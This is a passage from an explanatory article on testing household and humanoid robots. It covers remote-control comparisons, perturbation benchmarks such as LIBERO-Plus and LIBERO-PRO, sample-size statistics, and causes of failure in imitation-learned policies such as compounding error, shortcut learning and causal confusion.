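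A reporter from MIT Technology Review had a similar experience in 2026 with Tau Robotics, a San Francisco company that rents out cleaning humanoids. The reporter did not at first identify as a journalist when booking, so Tau had less chance to prepare a special demonstration. On the first visit, the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The second visit went better, but the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. By then, Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings.

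One of Tau's founders blamed the stalls on heat, which had shut down the remote pilot's equipment. Yet the company's chief executive said in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that the robot "doesn't know how to walk upstairs". Both statements can be true, since the robot may have needed a pilot because it lacked an ability, and then stalled because the pilot's equipment failed. Tau could check this by comparing when the robot stalled with when the equipment shut down.

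Other companies leave the amount of human help just as unclear. Gatsby, another San Francisco cleaning service, says that one of its robots cleaned an apartment in about three hours with no human cleaner present. Fox News' *Humanoid robot cleans first US apartment* adds that remote operators can take over the harder tasks. In China, the robot maker GigaAI has put 100 robots into household testing. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reports that one served breakfast in a model apartment in under eight minutes. That shows the robot can do the task, but calculating its failure rate would require a count of all its attempts.

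Figure's trials in September 2026 provide better evidence on learning, although the company ran them itself. Its robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes that were not in their training data. They completed the whole task in 56 percent of trials, compared with nine percent for a version trained without the company's recordings of human behaviour, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Figure kept the task-specific data and other training conditions the same. If it also used equivalent robots, the 47-point improvement came from training, and so a gap in training caused a large share of the other version's failures. The failures in the remaining 44 percent of trials could have had any of the causes above. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that independent researchers have not yet reviewed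 the results.

Short trials also tend to miss wear. An earlier Figure model worked for about 1,250 hours in a BMW factory, and the investment research firm Sacra reports that lessons about its forearm and wrist electronics led to a redesign. Two visits to an apartment would probably not reveal that kind of fault.

### Putting a person in control

A good way to tell mechanical faults from failures of the learned software is to have a person repeat the failed task by controlling the same robot remotely, seeing only what its sensors record and acting only through its motors. If the person reliably succeeds, the robot's body is not the obstacle, and its sensors provide enough information for the task. This rules out limits like that of a camera-only robot, which can't see whether a cable is live. The test can't show whether more training would be enough, because the person supplies the ability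 that the software may lack.

People have used this reasoning informally for years. MIT Technology Review's *Why everyone’s excited about household robots again* (2024) describes Mobile ALOHA, a cheap wheeled robot from Stanford that cooked shrimp and wiped up stains. Deepak Pathak, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought it disproved the belief that hardware was the main thing holding robots back. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from Tesla's Optimus robots, which served drinks in 2024, apparently under remote control. They lacked the software for bartending, not the hardware. This argument is convincing for pouring drinks at a party, but much less so for a full day's work in a kitchen, where heat and wear matter.

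A failure under remote control is harder to interpret. *Team Northeastern's Approach to ANA XPRIZE Avatar Final Testing* (2023) describes a contest for remotely operated robots in which one robot flipped over because its operator reversed without knowing there were boulders behind it. The robot could have avoided them if the operator had seen them. Engineers can test for this kind of failure by letting the operator stand beside the robot and watch it directly. If the operator then succeeds, the cameras or the display were probably at fault. If a practised operator with a clear view and a fast connection still fails, the robot's body is the most likely cause. The same paper reports that the only humanoids in the contest that did not fall had wheels instead of legs, which suggests that balance was a problem even with human operators.

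The comparison also needs many attempts under matched conditions. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson et al., 2022) compared the two arrangements in 16 search-and-rescue missions. One operator attributed a collision to "the luck of the draw" rather than to who was in control. A fair test therefore uses the same objects, time limits and number of retries for both, and mixes the order so that neither always runs with cooler motors.

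Suppose a household robot often drops mugs while lifting them onto a high shelf. Its engineers record 50 attempts by the learned policy and 50 by a remote operator, half with a cool shoulder motor and half with a hot one. These invented results show how many attempts succeed:

| Who controls the robot | Cool motor | Hot motor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 16 of 25 | 4 of 25 | 20 of 50 |
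| Remote operator | 24 of 25 | 20 of 25 | 44 of 50 |

The operator succeeds in 88 percent of attempts and the policy in 40 percent, with 50 attempts each. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is about 32 to 64 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The operator's success rate shows that the robot's body can do the task even when the motor is hot.

But heat still cuts the policy's success rate from 64 percent to 16 percent. It affects the operator much less, perhaps because the operator sees the arm sag and aims higher. If the policy trained only with a cool motor, it may never have learned this correction. Better cooling might bring the policy back to 64 percent, and so might training on recordings of a hot, sagging arm. Neither would explain why the policy does so much worse than the operator when the motor is cool. To see whether that difference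 comes from a gap in training, the engineers could retrain the policy on more varied mugs and shelves and test it on unfamiliar ones, as with the robot that stopped for a hose.

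## Testing robots under controlled changes

In the invented mug example, the engineers compared a cool motor with a hot one and kept everything else the same. Researchers use a similar method, called a perturbation test, to find out what a policy has learned. They take a task that the robot does well, change one thing, such as the camera angle, repeat the task many times and compare the success rates. If success falls from 95 to 40 percent when only the camera has moved, the new angle caused the drop. The task has to remain possible after the change, so a can that the robot is supposed to pick up must stay within reach.

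Most of these tests run in simulation, where thousands of attempts are practical and motors don't overheat. The usual starting point is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects around. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) calls it the default benchmark for vision-language-action models (VLAs). LIBERO includes 50 human demonstrations of each task. Developers typically train a model on these and then test it on 40 of the tasks, 50 times each. Recent models succeed in well over 90 percent of attempts.

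That score is less impressive than it looks because the test tasks have the same instructions, objects and backgrounds as the training tasks, and only the starting positions differ slightly (Zhou, Xu et al., *LIBERO-PRO*, 2025). A policy could do well just by repeating the movement it had learned for each scene.

### Seven kinds of change

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven things about the LIBERO tasks, one at a time, and tested ten VLAs, including several versions of the open model OpenVLA and π0 from the company Physical Intelligence. On the unchanged tasks, the models' success rates ranged from 76.5 to 97.6 percent. The table shows how many percentage points these rates fell after the changes, calculated from each model's results.

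| What changed | Average drop | Smallest and largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| Position, distance or angle of the main camera | 62 | 19 and 91 |
| Starting pose of the robot arm | 60 | 45 and 88 |
| Image noise, such as blur or fog | 40 | 10 and 70 |
| Layout (extra objects, or a moved target) | 30 | 15 and 61 |
| Lighting | 30 | 6 and 72 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 14 and 50 |
| Background textures | 23 | 3 and 65 |

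The drop reported in the abstract, from 95 percent success to below 30 percent under "modest perturbations", describes the worst cases. π0's success rate fell from 94 percent to 16 percent when the camera moved, and to 7 percent when the arm started in a different pose. OpenVLA-OFT, a refined version of OpenVLA, still succeeded in 60 percent of attempts when the camera moved.

The largest changes swung the camera tens of degrees around the table or doubled its distance from the scene. When Fei and colleagues assembled their final benchmark of 10,030 test cases, they also removed cases that all or most of the models had solved. A LIBERO-Plus score is therefore useful for comparing models but does not estimate how often a robot would fail in an ordinary kitchen.

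The choice of sensors explains part of the pattern. OpenVLA-OFT, which has a second camera on the robot's wrist, lost 37 points to camera changes, while a version without the wrist camera lost 79. The researchers moved only the main camera, so the wrist view stayed familiar. When they blacked out the main camera, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43 to 67 percent of attempts.

Rewording the instruction lowered the models' success rates relatively little. To test whether this was because the models understood language well, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all. Its success rate hardly changed on tasks that involve picking up a particular grocery item. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as butter instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm went for the original object in nearly all the recorded attempts.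 On these tasks, the model had apparently learned what to grasp in each scene and largely ignored the instruction.

Other models ignore instructions less. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". Average success fell to 26 percent for π0 and to 47 percent for its successor, π0.5. In one group of ten tasks that share the same scene and differ only in the goal, π0.5 succeeded in 11 percent of attempts, about what it would get by picking a goal at random. These models seem to use the instruction, at least when the scene alone doesn't show what the task is.

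In a real kitchen, several things change at once. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT. If two changes lowered success independently, the success rate with both would equal the product of the rates with each alone, divided by the rate with no change. For example, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97 percent of attempts without changes, 60 percent with camera changes and 77 percent with image noise, so it should succeed in about 48 percent with both. The measured rates were consistently lower than this rule predicts. Changing one thing at a time shows what causes a failure, but it therefore tends to overstate how robust the robot would be in use.

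### Grasping at nothing

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 on altered LIBERO tasks, with 50 attempts per task, and reported that scores above 90 percent fell to zero. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed on the empty space where it usually stood. The arm also carried out its usual movement when the instruction was a string of random letters. They concluded that the models had memorised sequences of actions instead of understanding the tasks.

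On the benchmark's leaderboard, OpenVLA and π0 score zero when objects swap places or the task changes, but between 79 and 98 percent when the objects look different or the instruction is reworded. A policy that repeats a learned movement would produce the same pattern, because that movement still works when only the objects' appearance or the instruction's wording has changed.

π0.5 doesn't fit this explanation as well. Singh and Kanjilal moved the target object by measured distances along one side of the table and gave π0.5 200 attempts at each distance. It succeeded in 91 percent of attempts at 7 cm, 60 percent at 14 cm, 11 percent at 28 cm and none at 35 cm. An arm that only repeated a fixed path would miss an object 14 cm away nearly every time, so π0.5 must be responding to where the object is, though not well enough. At 35 cm, the object was beyond the arm's reach in five of the ten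 tasks, but π0.5 also failed every attempt at the other five.

The near-zero scores on changed tasks may be partly due to how the test is run. LIBERO-PRO writes the new goal and the new instruction into a task file, but the programs that usually run the test take the instruction from the file's name, which stays the same. A model could therefore follow the old instruction correctly and fail because it is scored on the new goal. Singh and Kanjilal could not establish which leaderboard entries this affects. They cite an independent re-test in which π0.5 succeeded in 4 percent of changed tasks with the old instruction and 26 percent with the new one. These figures come from an online discussion thread and are not peer-reviewed, but they cast doubt on the leaderboard's 1 percent.

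Results on a benchmark called LIBERO-Gen are broadly similar. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, divides tests into three levels: conditions like those in training, new combinations of familiar elements, and new domains. π0.5 did best of the models tested, with success rates of 64.0 percent on new spatial combinations and 21.2 percent on new task combinations. So even the best model usually, but not always, failed when it had to combine familiar parts into a new task.

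*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), from a team that shares members with LIBERO-PRO's, is more cautious about memorisation. It describes the same behaviour with replaced objects and meaningless instructions, but says these observations "do not by themselves establish memorization as the underlying failure mechanism." The team tested 17 policies under 22 changes made before an attempt and 20 made during it, such as moving an object while the arm was already working. Changes during an attempt lowered the policies' scores by 26.5 points on average.

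### Are the tests measuring the fine-tuning?

Many of these models first learn from large, varied collections of robot data. Developers then fine-tune them on LIBERO, where all 50 demonstrations of a task use almost the same layout. If the soup is always in the same place, this training does not penalise a model for moving to that place without locating the soup. The tests may therefore show the effects of narrow fine-tuning more than the capabilities that earlier training could support.

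Researchers can check this by varying the fine-tuning data. Fei and colleagues collected more than 20,000 successful attempts in altered scenes and trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its overall LIBERO-Plus score rose from 67.9 to 79.5 percent, and its score under camera changes rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent. The new data did not vary the arm's starting pose, and the score under changes to that pose rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent. The camera result supports the objection, since the same network performed well with moved cameras once its training included them. But the new camera angles were only five degrees from those in the test, so the model did not have to generalise far.

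The improvement also did not carry over to LIBERO-Pro2.0. Under changes made before an attempt, the model with the varied data averaged 59.2 percent, and a comparable version without that data averaged 59.3. In the category that includes camera changes, the model with the varied data scored slightly lower, at 45.0 percent against 49.7. LIBERO-Pro2.0 uses only eight test tasks, so small differences mean little, but a general gain in robustness should have been visible.

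Singh and Kanjilal, who work at a robotics company, varied the layout much more thoroughly. They generated about 133,000 training attempts with objects and furniture in random positions, and trained a small new model, RageVLA, on them. It succeeded in 59 percent of LIBERO-PRO's tests with swapped objects, compared with 21 percent for π0.5. When the target was moved 28 cm, it succeeded in 87 percent of attempts, compared with 11 percent for π0.5. Singh and Kanjilal also gave RageVLA false object positions while leaving the camera images correct. Its success rate fell from 96.5 to 21.5 percent even in the original layouts, which is good evidence that it acts on the object positions it is given.

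RageVLA's training data did not vary the objects' colours or textures, and the model is weak, as one would expect, at handling altered objects. On LIBERO's longer tasks with such objects, it scored 45 percent and π0.5 scored 92 percent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because RageVLA also has a separate perception module trained on exact labels from the simulator. All the results come from one training run, in simulation.

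In *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model Against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a different training method, RobustVLA. They train a policy against the most damaging errors they can add to its movements, and teach it to act consistently when its input changes but the task doesn't. An algorithm repeatedly searches for the kind of disturbance that currently does the most harm. Averaged over 17 disturbances, RobustVLA improved success by 12.6 points with π0 as the base model and by 10.4 with OpenVLA. They also found that earlier methods for making models robust to visual changes did not help with other kinds of change, which fits the LIBERO-Pro2.0 result.

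Another way to test the objection is to leave out the demonstrations. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, started with a general-purpose reasoning model and let it practise LIBERO tasks by trial and error, with a reward for success. It succeeded in only 74.4 percent of attempts on the ordinary tasks, compared with 96.9 percent for π0.5. But its success rate fell by just 17 points, to about 57 percent, both when the researchers changed the task and when they swapped the objects. They compare this with 0.75 percent for π0.5 on changed tasks, but that figure comes from the original LIBERO-PRO results and may reflect the wrong instruction. The new model still does about twice as well as π0.5 did in the re-test, where it scored 26 percent. The new model is more robust but slow, because it reasons before every movement, which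 takes over four seconds on average even on very fast hardware.

The objection is therefore partly right, but narrow fine-tuning doesn't fully explain the failures. Tang and colleagues also report results for four general-purpose policies trained on DROID, a large collection of data from real robots, and tested on 120 simulated tasks. These policies weren't fine-tuned on LIBERO, yet they succeeded in only 7 to 37 percent of attempts. The change from real images in training to simulated ones in testing probably lowered their scores.

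### Scores in 2026

Newer models do much better on LIBERO-Plus, even without training on varied versions of the tasks. The best of the ten original models scored 69.6 percent. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 84.6 percent for π0.5, *PINT* (2026) reports 81.0 percent for its best model (8,129 successes in 10,030 attempts), and *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0 percent for ABot-M0. Changes that mainly affect what the camera sees have evidently become less of a problem.

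Results on LIBERO-PRO's two hardest changes vary much more. The table also includes the models PatchWAM, from *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026), and VPP2, from *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026).

| Model | Objects swapped | Task changed |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% on the leaderboard, 26% in the re-test |
| PatchWAM | 9% | 5% |
| VPP2 | 42% | 48% |
| RageVLA | 59% | 52% |
| Reasoning model of Tang and colleagues | 57% | 57% |

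PatchWAM, a recent model, succeeds in 98.4 percent of tasks on the standard LIBERO test but almost always fails when objects swap places. Apart from π0.5, whose entry is uncertain, even the best models in the table fail more than 40 percent of the time.

Control programs written by a large language model do far better on the swapped objects. In *ASPIRE* (2026), the model writes a program for each task, tries it on practice layouts and corrects it. With Claude Opus 5.5, these programs succeeded in 99.2 percent of attempts on ten tasks. Preparing each program took about 51 minutes and cost about $18. ASPIRE also uses depth measurements and separate tools for finding objects and planning movements, so its score is weak evidence of what a single network could learn from camera images. But it does show that the arm could physically do these ten tasks after the swap.

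### How many attempts are enough

A simulator can run 2,000 attempts overnight, but tests on real robots often have only 20 because someone has to supervise the robot and reset the scene each time. Suppose a real robot picks up a cup in 18 of 20 attempts, and in 13 of 20 after someone moves its camera. That drop, from 90 to 65 percent, looks like a serious problem.

Twenty attempts are too few to rule out luck, though. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true success rates that fit the count reasonably well, is 70 to 97 percent before the move and 43 to 82 percent after it. These ranges come from the Wilson method, which suits small samples. A related method gives a range of −1 to 48 percentage points for the drop. Moving the camera may have made no difference, or it may have halved the robot's success rate. If it made no difference, a gap this large would still appear in about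 one in eight such experiments.

The engineers would need about 43 attempts in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true fall in the success rate from 90 to 65 percent. With 100 attempts in each and the same success rates, the interval for the drop would narrow to between 14 and 36 percentage points.

Using the same starting positions in both conditions helps distinguish a real difference from luck. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compared an original policy with a modified one on the same 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks. Under camera changes, the modified policy alone succeeded on 71 tasks, and the original alone succeeded on nine. If the two were equally good, those 80 tasks would have split about evenly, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. In the cup example, even perfect matching might not rule out luck. If the robot went from success to failure at exactly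 five starting positions and from failure to success at none, there would still be a one in 16 chance of all five differences going the same way by luck.

More attempts at the same task don't make up for a lack of variety. Having a robot try to pick up one red cup 200 times gives a precise estimate of its success rate with that cup, but little evidence of how well it would pick up a glass.

### Tests on real robots

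Tang and colleagues tested their model on a real two-armed robot that it had never controlled in training, and none of its training data came from real robots. They gave it 30 attempts, 20 at picking up ten different objects and ten at pushing blocks into a row. It succeeded in 18. The original reasoning model, without the robot training, succeeded in none, and a version trained only on LIBERO, which didn't include these two tasks, succeeded in seven.

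The 95 percent intervals are 42 to 75 percent for the final model, 12 to 41 percent for the LIBERO version and 0 to 11 percent for the original. Practice in simulation clearly helped on a real robot. It is less clear how much the final model's success rate fell between simulation and the real world, because it succeeded in about 75 percent of simulated attempts at the same two tasks, the upper end of its real-world interval. The experimenters also described the robot and its cameras to the model in words, and Tang and colleagues say the model's performance depends heavily on this description.

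Guo and colleagues tested RobustVLA on a real arm under four types of disturbance. It beat π0 by 65.6 percentage points when both had only 25 demonstrations, and by 30 points when demonstrations were plentiful. The smaller gain with more data suggests that π0's problem was partly a shortage of data. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of attempts. If each model made only ten, a 30-point difference could mean nine successes against six, which could easily be luck.

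Figure's trials in 30 unfamiliar homes compared two sets of training data, so they don't show how much the unfamiliar surroundings reduced the robots' performance. Figure would also need to test the robots on the same tasks in homes that were in the training data to measure that.

### From a drop to a verdict

A steep drop means that the robot's success depended on something that the experimenters changed. Which verdict it supports depends on what happens next.

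A policy running alone in a simulator has no remote operators or traffic rules, so a staffing decision or a badly set priority can't explain its failure, but a design fault could. For example, a robot whose only camera stands on a tripod will perform worse whenever someone moves the tripod, and adding a wrist camera may help more than new training data. The test itself may also be at fault, as with the outdated instructions and the objects out of reach. Having a person control the simulated arm using the same camera images could show whether the changed task is still possible.

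The evidence that these failures come from a gap in training is strongest for moved cameras, because OpenVLA-OFT recovered almost completely when trained on more varied data with nearly the same method. The evidence is weaker for moved objects, because RageVLA did far better than π0.5 but had a new design as well as new data.

A practical limit is more plausible if robots need separate data for every kind of change. The lack of any improvement on LIBERO-Pro2.0 is a warning sign, because a home contains many more kinds of change than a benchmark does. But one failed transfer on eight tasks can't settle the question.

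A drop in success rate, however steep, can't establish a limit in principle, because it describes one trained network, and a different network, or the same one trained differently, might do better. Several learned policies now succeed in around half of the changed tasks on which older ones score zero on the leaderboard, so learned policies can do more than repeat the movements in their demonstrations. Success rates near 60 percent don't show whether learned policies can become reliable enough for use around people, which is a much harder question.

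## Why learned behaviour breaks down in unfamiliar conditions

A perturbation test shows which change makes a policy fail, but not why. Researchers have described at least five causes, each with a different remedy. For some, collecting more data helps only if it is the right kind of data, and for one it does not help at all.

### Compounding error

Most of the robot policies in the benchmark tests learned by imitation. Developers record people doing a task, then train a network to predict what the person did at each moment from the sensor readings at that moment. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of this, is prone to compounding error. The recordings mostly show situations that a competent person gets into, so a small mistake puts the robot in a slightly different situation, where it is more likely to make another mistake, and it drifts further from anything in the recordings.

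Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad it can get. Suppose a task has T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1, and the policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in situations that the demonstrator visits. If J is the expected total cost, then

J(policy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

The square appears because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and, in the worst case, spoil all the steps that follow. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight, meaning that in some tasks the growth is quadratic.

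A robot with a 0.1 percent chance of a mistake at each of 500 steps has a 39 percent chance of making at least one. If it recovers immediately every time, it will take an average of 0.5 wrong steps. If it never recovers, and every step after the first mistake is wrong, the average is about 107, within the bound of 250. When the task is twice as long, the average is one wrong step with recovery and about 368 without it.

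Ross and colleagues trained a simple program to steer a kart in a racing game by imitating a human player. Giving it more laps of human driving did not reduce how often the kart fell off the track, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to get back from the edge. The researchers then used a method they called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The program drives, and the player gives the correct action for each situation it gets into. The researchers add these corrections to the data, retrain the program and repeat. With one new lap per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

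Under certain assumptions, DAgger replaces the square with a linear bound:

J(policy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + uTε + a constant

Here, ε is the error rate of the best available policy in the situations the learner itself reached, and u is the largest number of wrong steps that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. If a mistake adds at most ten wrong steps, the robot in the example would take about five wrong steps in total, plus the constant. But u can be as large as T when a mistake can't be undone, as when a robot drops a glass, and this makes the bound quadratic again. The proof also assumes that some policy of the chosen kind can imitate the expert well in the new situations, and that the training method does nearly as well over many rounds as the best single policy would have done. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cautions that such bounds do not guarantee good performance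 with a finite amount of data.

The corrections are also hard to collect. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), constant switching between the policy and the expert makes the robot oscillate, so people find it hard to give useful corrections. One variant therefore lets the person decide when to take over. *Physical AI* describes another, in which the robot requests help when it estimates that a situation is new or risky.

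The quadratic bound treats each action as right or wrong, like pressing a button in a game. A robot arm's commands are continuous, so a learned command is nearly always slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that this error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the demonstrator is consistent and the physical system damps disturbances by itself. For example, if an error of a hundredth of a millimetre grows by two percent per step, it reaches about 20 centimetres after 500 steps.

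The proof uses two systems with different physics that the learner can't distinguish using the demonstrations alone. The corrections that stabilise one system destabilise the other. Sending no commands would keep both stable, but would not imitate the demonstrator. In a simulation of a system built to be this hard, sending no commands produced larger errors at first but eventually smaller ones than every learned policy.

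This result applies to policies that respond smoothly to the current state alone and have little or no randomness. Many current robot policies fall outside the proof. Some use action chunking, choosing several actions at once and carrying them out before responding to new observations. Some are diffusion policies, which generate actions from random noise. Simchowitz and colleagues found that both methods reduced the error in their simulation. They also proved that ordinary behaviour cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) likewise proposes chunking and more exploratory demonstrations as remedies.

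Nobody has fully explained why chunking helps. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a policy which chooses a new action at every step, but from an older observation, reduces compounding error as much as chunking does. It also shows that chunking only partly solves the problem in the worst case, because with chunks of k actions over H steps, the error still grows at least in proportion to (k + 1)^(H/k). In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added small errors to a policy's actions and found that they did not consistently shrink, whether the policy finished its chunk or chose new actions straight after the disturbance. This suggests that chunking's success depends on more than stopping errors from growing.

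Engineers can recognise compounding error when success falls as the task gets longer, more demonstrations of the same kind don't help, and the robot does well again if someone puts it back on the usual path halfway through. This is usually considered a gap in training, because existing methods can close it with corrections from the right situations. It may become a practical limit if those situations are too dangerous to create deliberately, such as a car sliding towards pedestrians, although a good simulator might avoid the problem.

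Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that if the physical system can be unstable, as a walking robot is, no method that learns only from demonstrations can always prevent its errors from growing exponentially. This is a limit in principle, but only on learning from demonstrations that are too narrow. It doesn't apply to a robot that can practise or ask for corrections.

### Shortcut learning

A policy can also fail at the first step because it learned to respond to the wrong thing. In shortcut learning, a policy relies on a feature that is irrelevant to the task but accompanied it in the training data. If every recording of a robot folding towels came from the left-hand camera, the policy may treat that view as the signal to fold towels.

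Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied shortcut learning in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings. The recordings come from separate laboratories with their own rooms, cameras and tasks, so the background often reveals the task. In a simulator, they instructed three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task from a different part of the collection.

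To measure how much the camera view reveals about the task, Xing and colleagues use normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the view reveals nothing and 1 if it reveals everything. For two equally large sets of recordings that share neither views nor tasks, it equals

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety of views and tasks within the two sets, measured in bits. If each set has a single view and a single task, C is 0 and the measure is 1. If each has four equally common views and four equally common tasks, C is 8 and the measure falls to one third. The view still shows which set a scene belongs to, however. That clue disappears if both sets contain the same views in the same proportions.

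The researchers then tested two remedies on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0 on one task filmed from one camera position and another task filmed from a second position. When they swapped the positions, the policy succeeded in only 20 percent of attempts and often did the task it had learned from that camera position, whatever the instruction. Adding recordings of a third object, filmed from both positions, eliminated this error and raised success with swapped positions to 75 percent. Adding computer-generated images of each scene from the other camera's position instead raised success to 55 percent. Even if each figure came from only 20 attempts, luck would be unlikely to explain the rise from 20 to 75 percent, though it could easily explain the difference between the two remedies.

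The added recordings worked because they broke the link between view and task. Adding views without breaking that link can make performance worse. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera views from two to ten but gave each task its own view. MiniVLA, a small VLA, then failed every time a task came with an unfamiliar view, because each view had identified exactly one task during training.

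A robot that follows a shortcut often moves smoothly but does the wrong thing, such as reaching for the wrong object, whereas a robot with compounding error starts well and then drifts off course. Engineers can confirm a shortcut by keeping the task the same and changing the feature they suspect the robot relies on. The benchmark models that behaved as usual without a meaningful instruction were following a shortcut, because they chose their actions from the scene alone.

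The real-arm experiment is good evidence that the failure came from a gap in training, since the same network recovered after a modest amount of data was added. Extending the remedy to a whole household is harder. Rooms, lighting, furniture and camera positions can all become shortcuts, and Xing and colleagues say that pursuing generalisation across every factor at once is untenable with current ways of collecting data. They recommend fixing the factors that matter least and varying the rest systematically. They have not tested their remedies on the full collection or identified which shortcuts its policies use. There could still be a practical limit for a robot that must work in any home.

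### Causal confusion

Giving a policy more information can make it worse at imitation. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard can predict braking in the recordings very accurately from the light. On the road, it brakes only when the light is already on, but the light comes on only when it brakes. A network without the dashboard in its input has to rely on other cues, such as a pedestrian ahead, and drives better.

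Causal confusion is a kind of shortcut in which the policy mistakes something that accompanies an expert's action for its cause. It is especially troublesome when the misleading feature is an effect of the policy's own behaviour. In recordings, such a feature nearly always predicts the expert's action correctly. If a driver changes between braking and not braking once in every hundred video frames, a policy that repeats the last action would be right 99 percent of the time, but wrong whenever the driver needs to start or stop braking.

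De Haan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical networks on the same demonstrations of several simple games and control tasks, but gave only one of them its own previous action as input. Both learned to predict the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings held back from training. When the networks had to perform the tasks themselves, the one with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the other, or failed completely. In Pong, it predicted the expert's actions more accurately than the other network but played worse.

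Wang and colleagues trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't. But when driving, it covered only about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), though the collision figures varied widely.

In several of the driverless-car failures, software lost track of a person or an instruction. Those cars needed better memory, but simply adding past observations to a policy that learns by imitation may teach it to repeat what it did a moment ago.

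The telltale sign is that a policy gets better at predicting recordings while its behaviour gets worse. Hiding the suspect input and retraining tests this directly. De Haan and colleagues automated the search for which inputs to hide. They trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden. To find the subset that worked best, they either asked an expert about situations where the subsets led to different actions, or let the candidate policies act and scored the results. They report needing far fewer expert answers than DAgger did.

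This failure also comes from a gap in training, but the missing data have to come from intervention, because recordings alone generally can't show which of two linked events caused the other. This is a limit in principle for a system that only watches, unless its designers add assumptions about what causes what, though it doesn't apply to a robot that can try things out.

### Underspecification

Shortcuts and causal confusion are possible because several policies often fit the training data equally well. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification. Models that get the same score on an ordinary test can behave very differently after conditions change.

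*CIVIL* (2025), a paper on teaching robots by demonstration, gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee with a cup that always stands next to a bowl. Suppose the bowl is always 20 cm to the right of the cup. The robot could find the cup by looking at it, by looking at the bowl and subtracting 20 cm, or by combining the two:

estimated position = w × (cup position) + (1 − w) × (bowl position − 20 cm)

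Every value of w gives the right answer in training, so no amount of this data can determine which one the robot learns. If someone moves the bowl by 10 cm, the estimate is off by (1 − w) × 10 cm. A robot with w = 1 still grasps the cup, one with w = 0.5 misses by 5 cm, and one with w = 0 misses by 10 cm.

Results from the LIBERO benchmark show a similar pattern. PatchWAM and RageVLA do about equally well on the unchanged tasks, but RageVLA does far better when objects swap places. The two models have different designs and training data, so this isn't a pure case of underspecification. The Pong experiment is closer to one, because its networks had the same design and demonstrations and differed only in whether they could see the previous action.

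A more direct test is to train the same network several times on the same data, changing only the random starting values. If every version does well in familiar conditions but their scores vary widely in changed ones, the training data do not determine what the policy should do in the changed conditions. If they all fail in the same way, the cause is more likely to be an easily learned shortcut or a shortage of information.

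The best remedy is data that separate the candidates, such as a few recordings with the bowl in other places. Engineers can also choose the version that does best in changed conditions, but they then need to test it in a fresh set of conditions, because the best of ten versions will have done well partly by luck. No amount of testing in familiar conditions helps.

Underspecification supports the view that these failures come from a gap in training, and it is one reason why a single trained network's failure can't prove that learned capability is limited in principle. There may still be a practical limit if there are too many kinds of change to test, because two policies that appear equally good may differ on any kind that engineers leave out.

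### Missing information

The remaining cause is missing sensor information, which can make any policy fail. If the sensors do not capture what a task requires, no training method can supply it. For example, a robot with only a camera cannot tell a live cable from a dead one.

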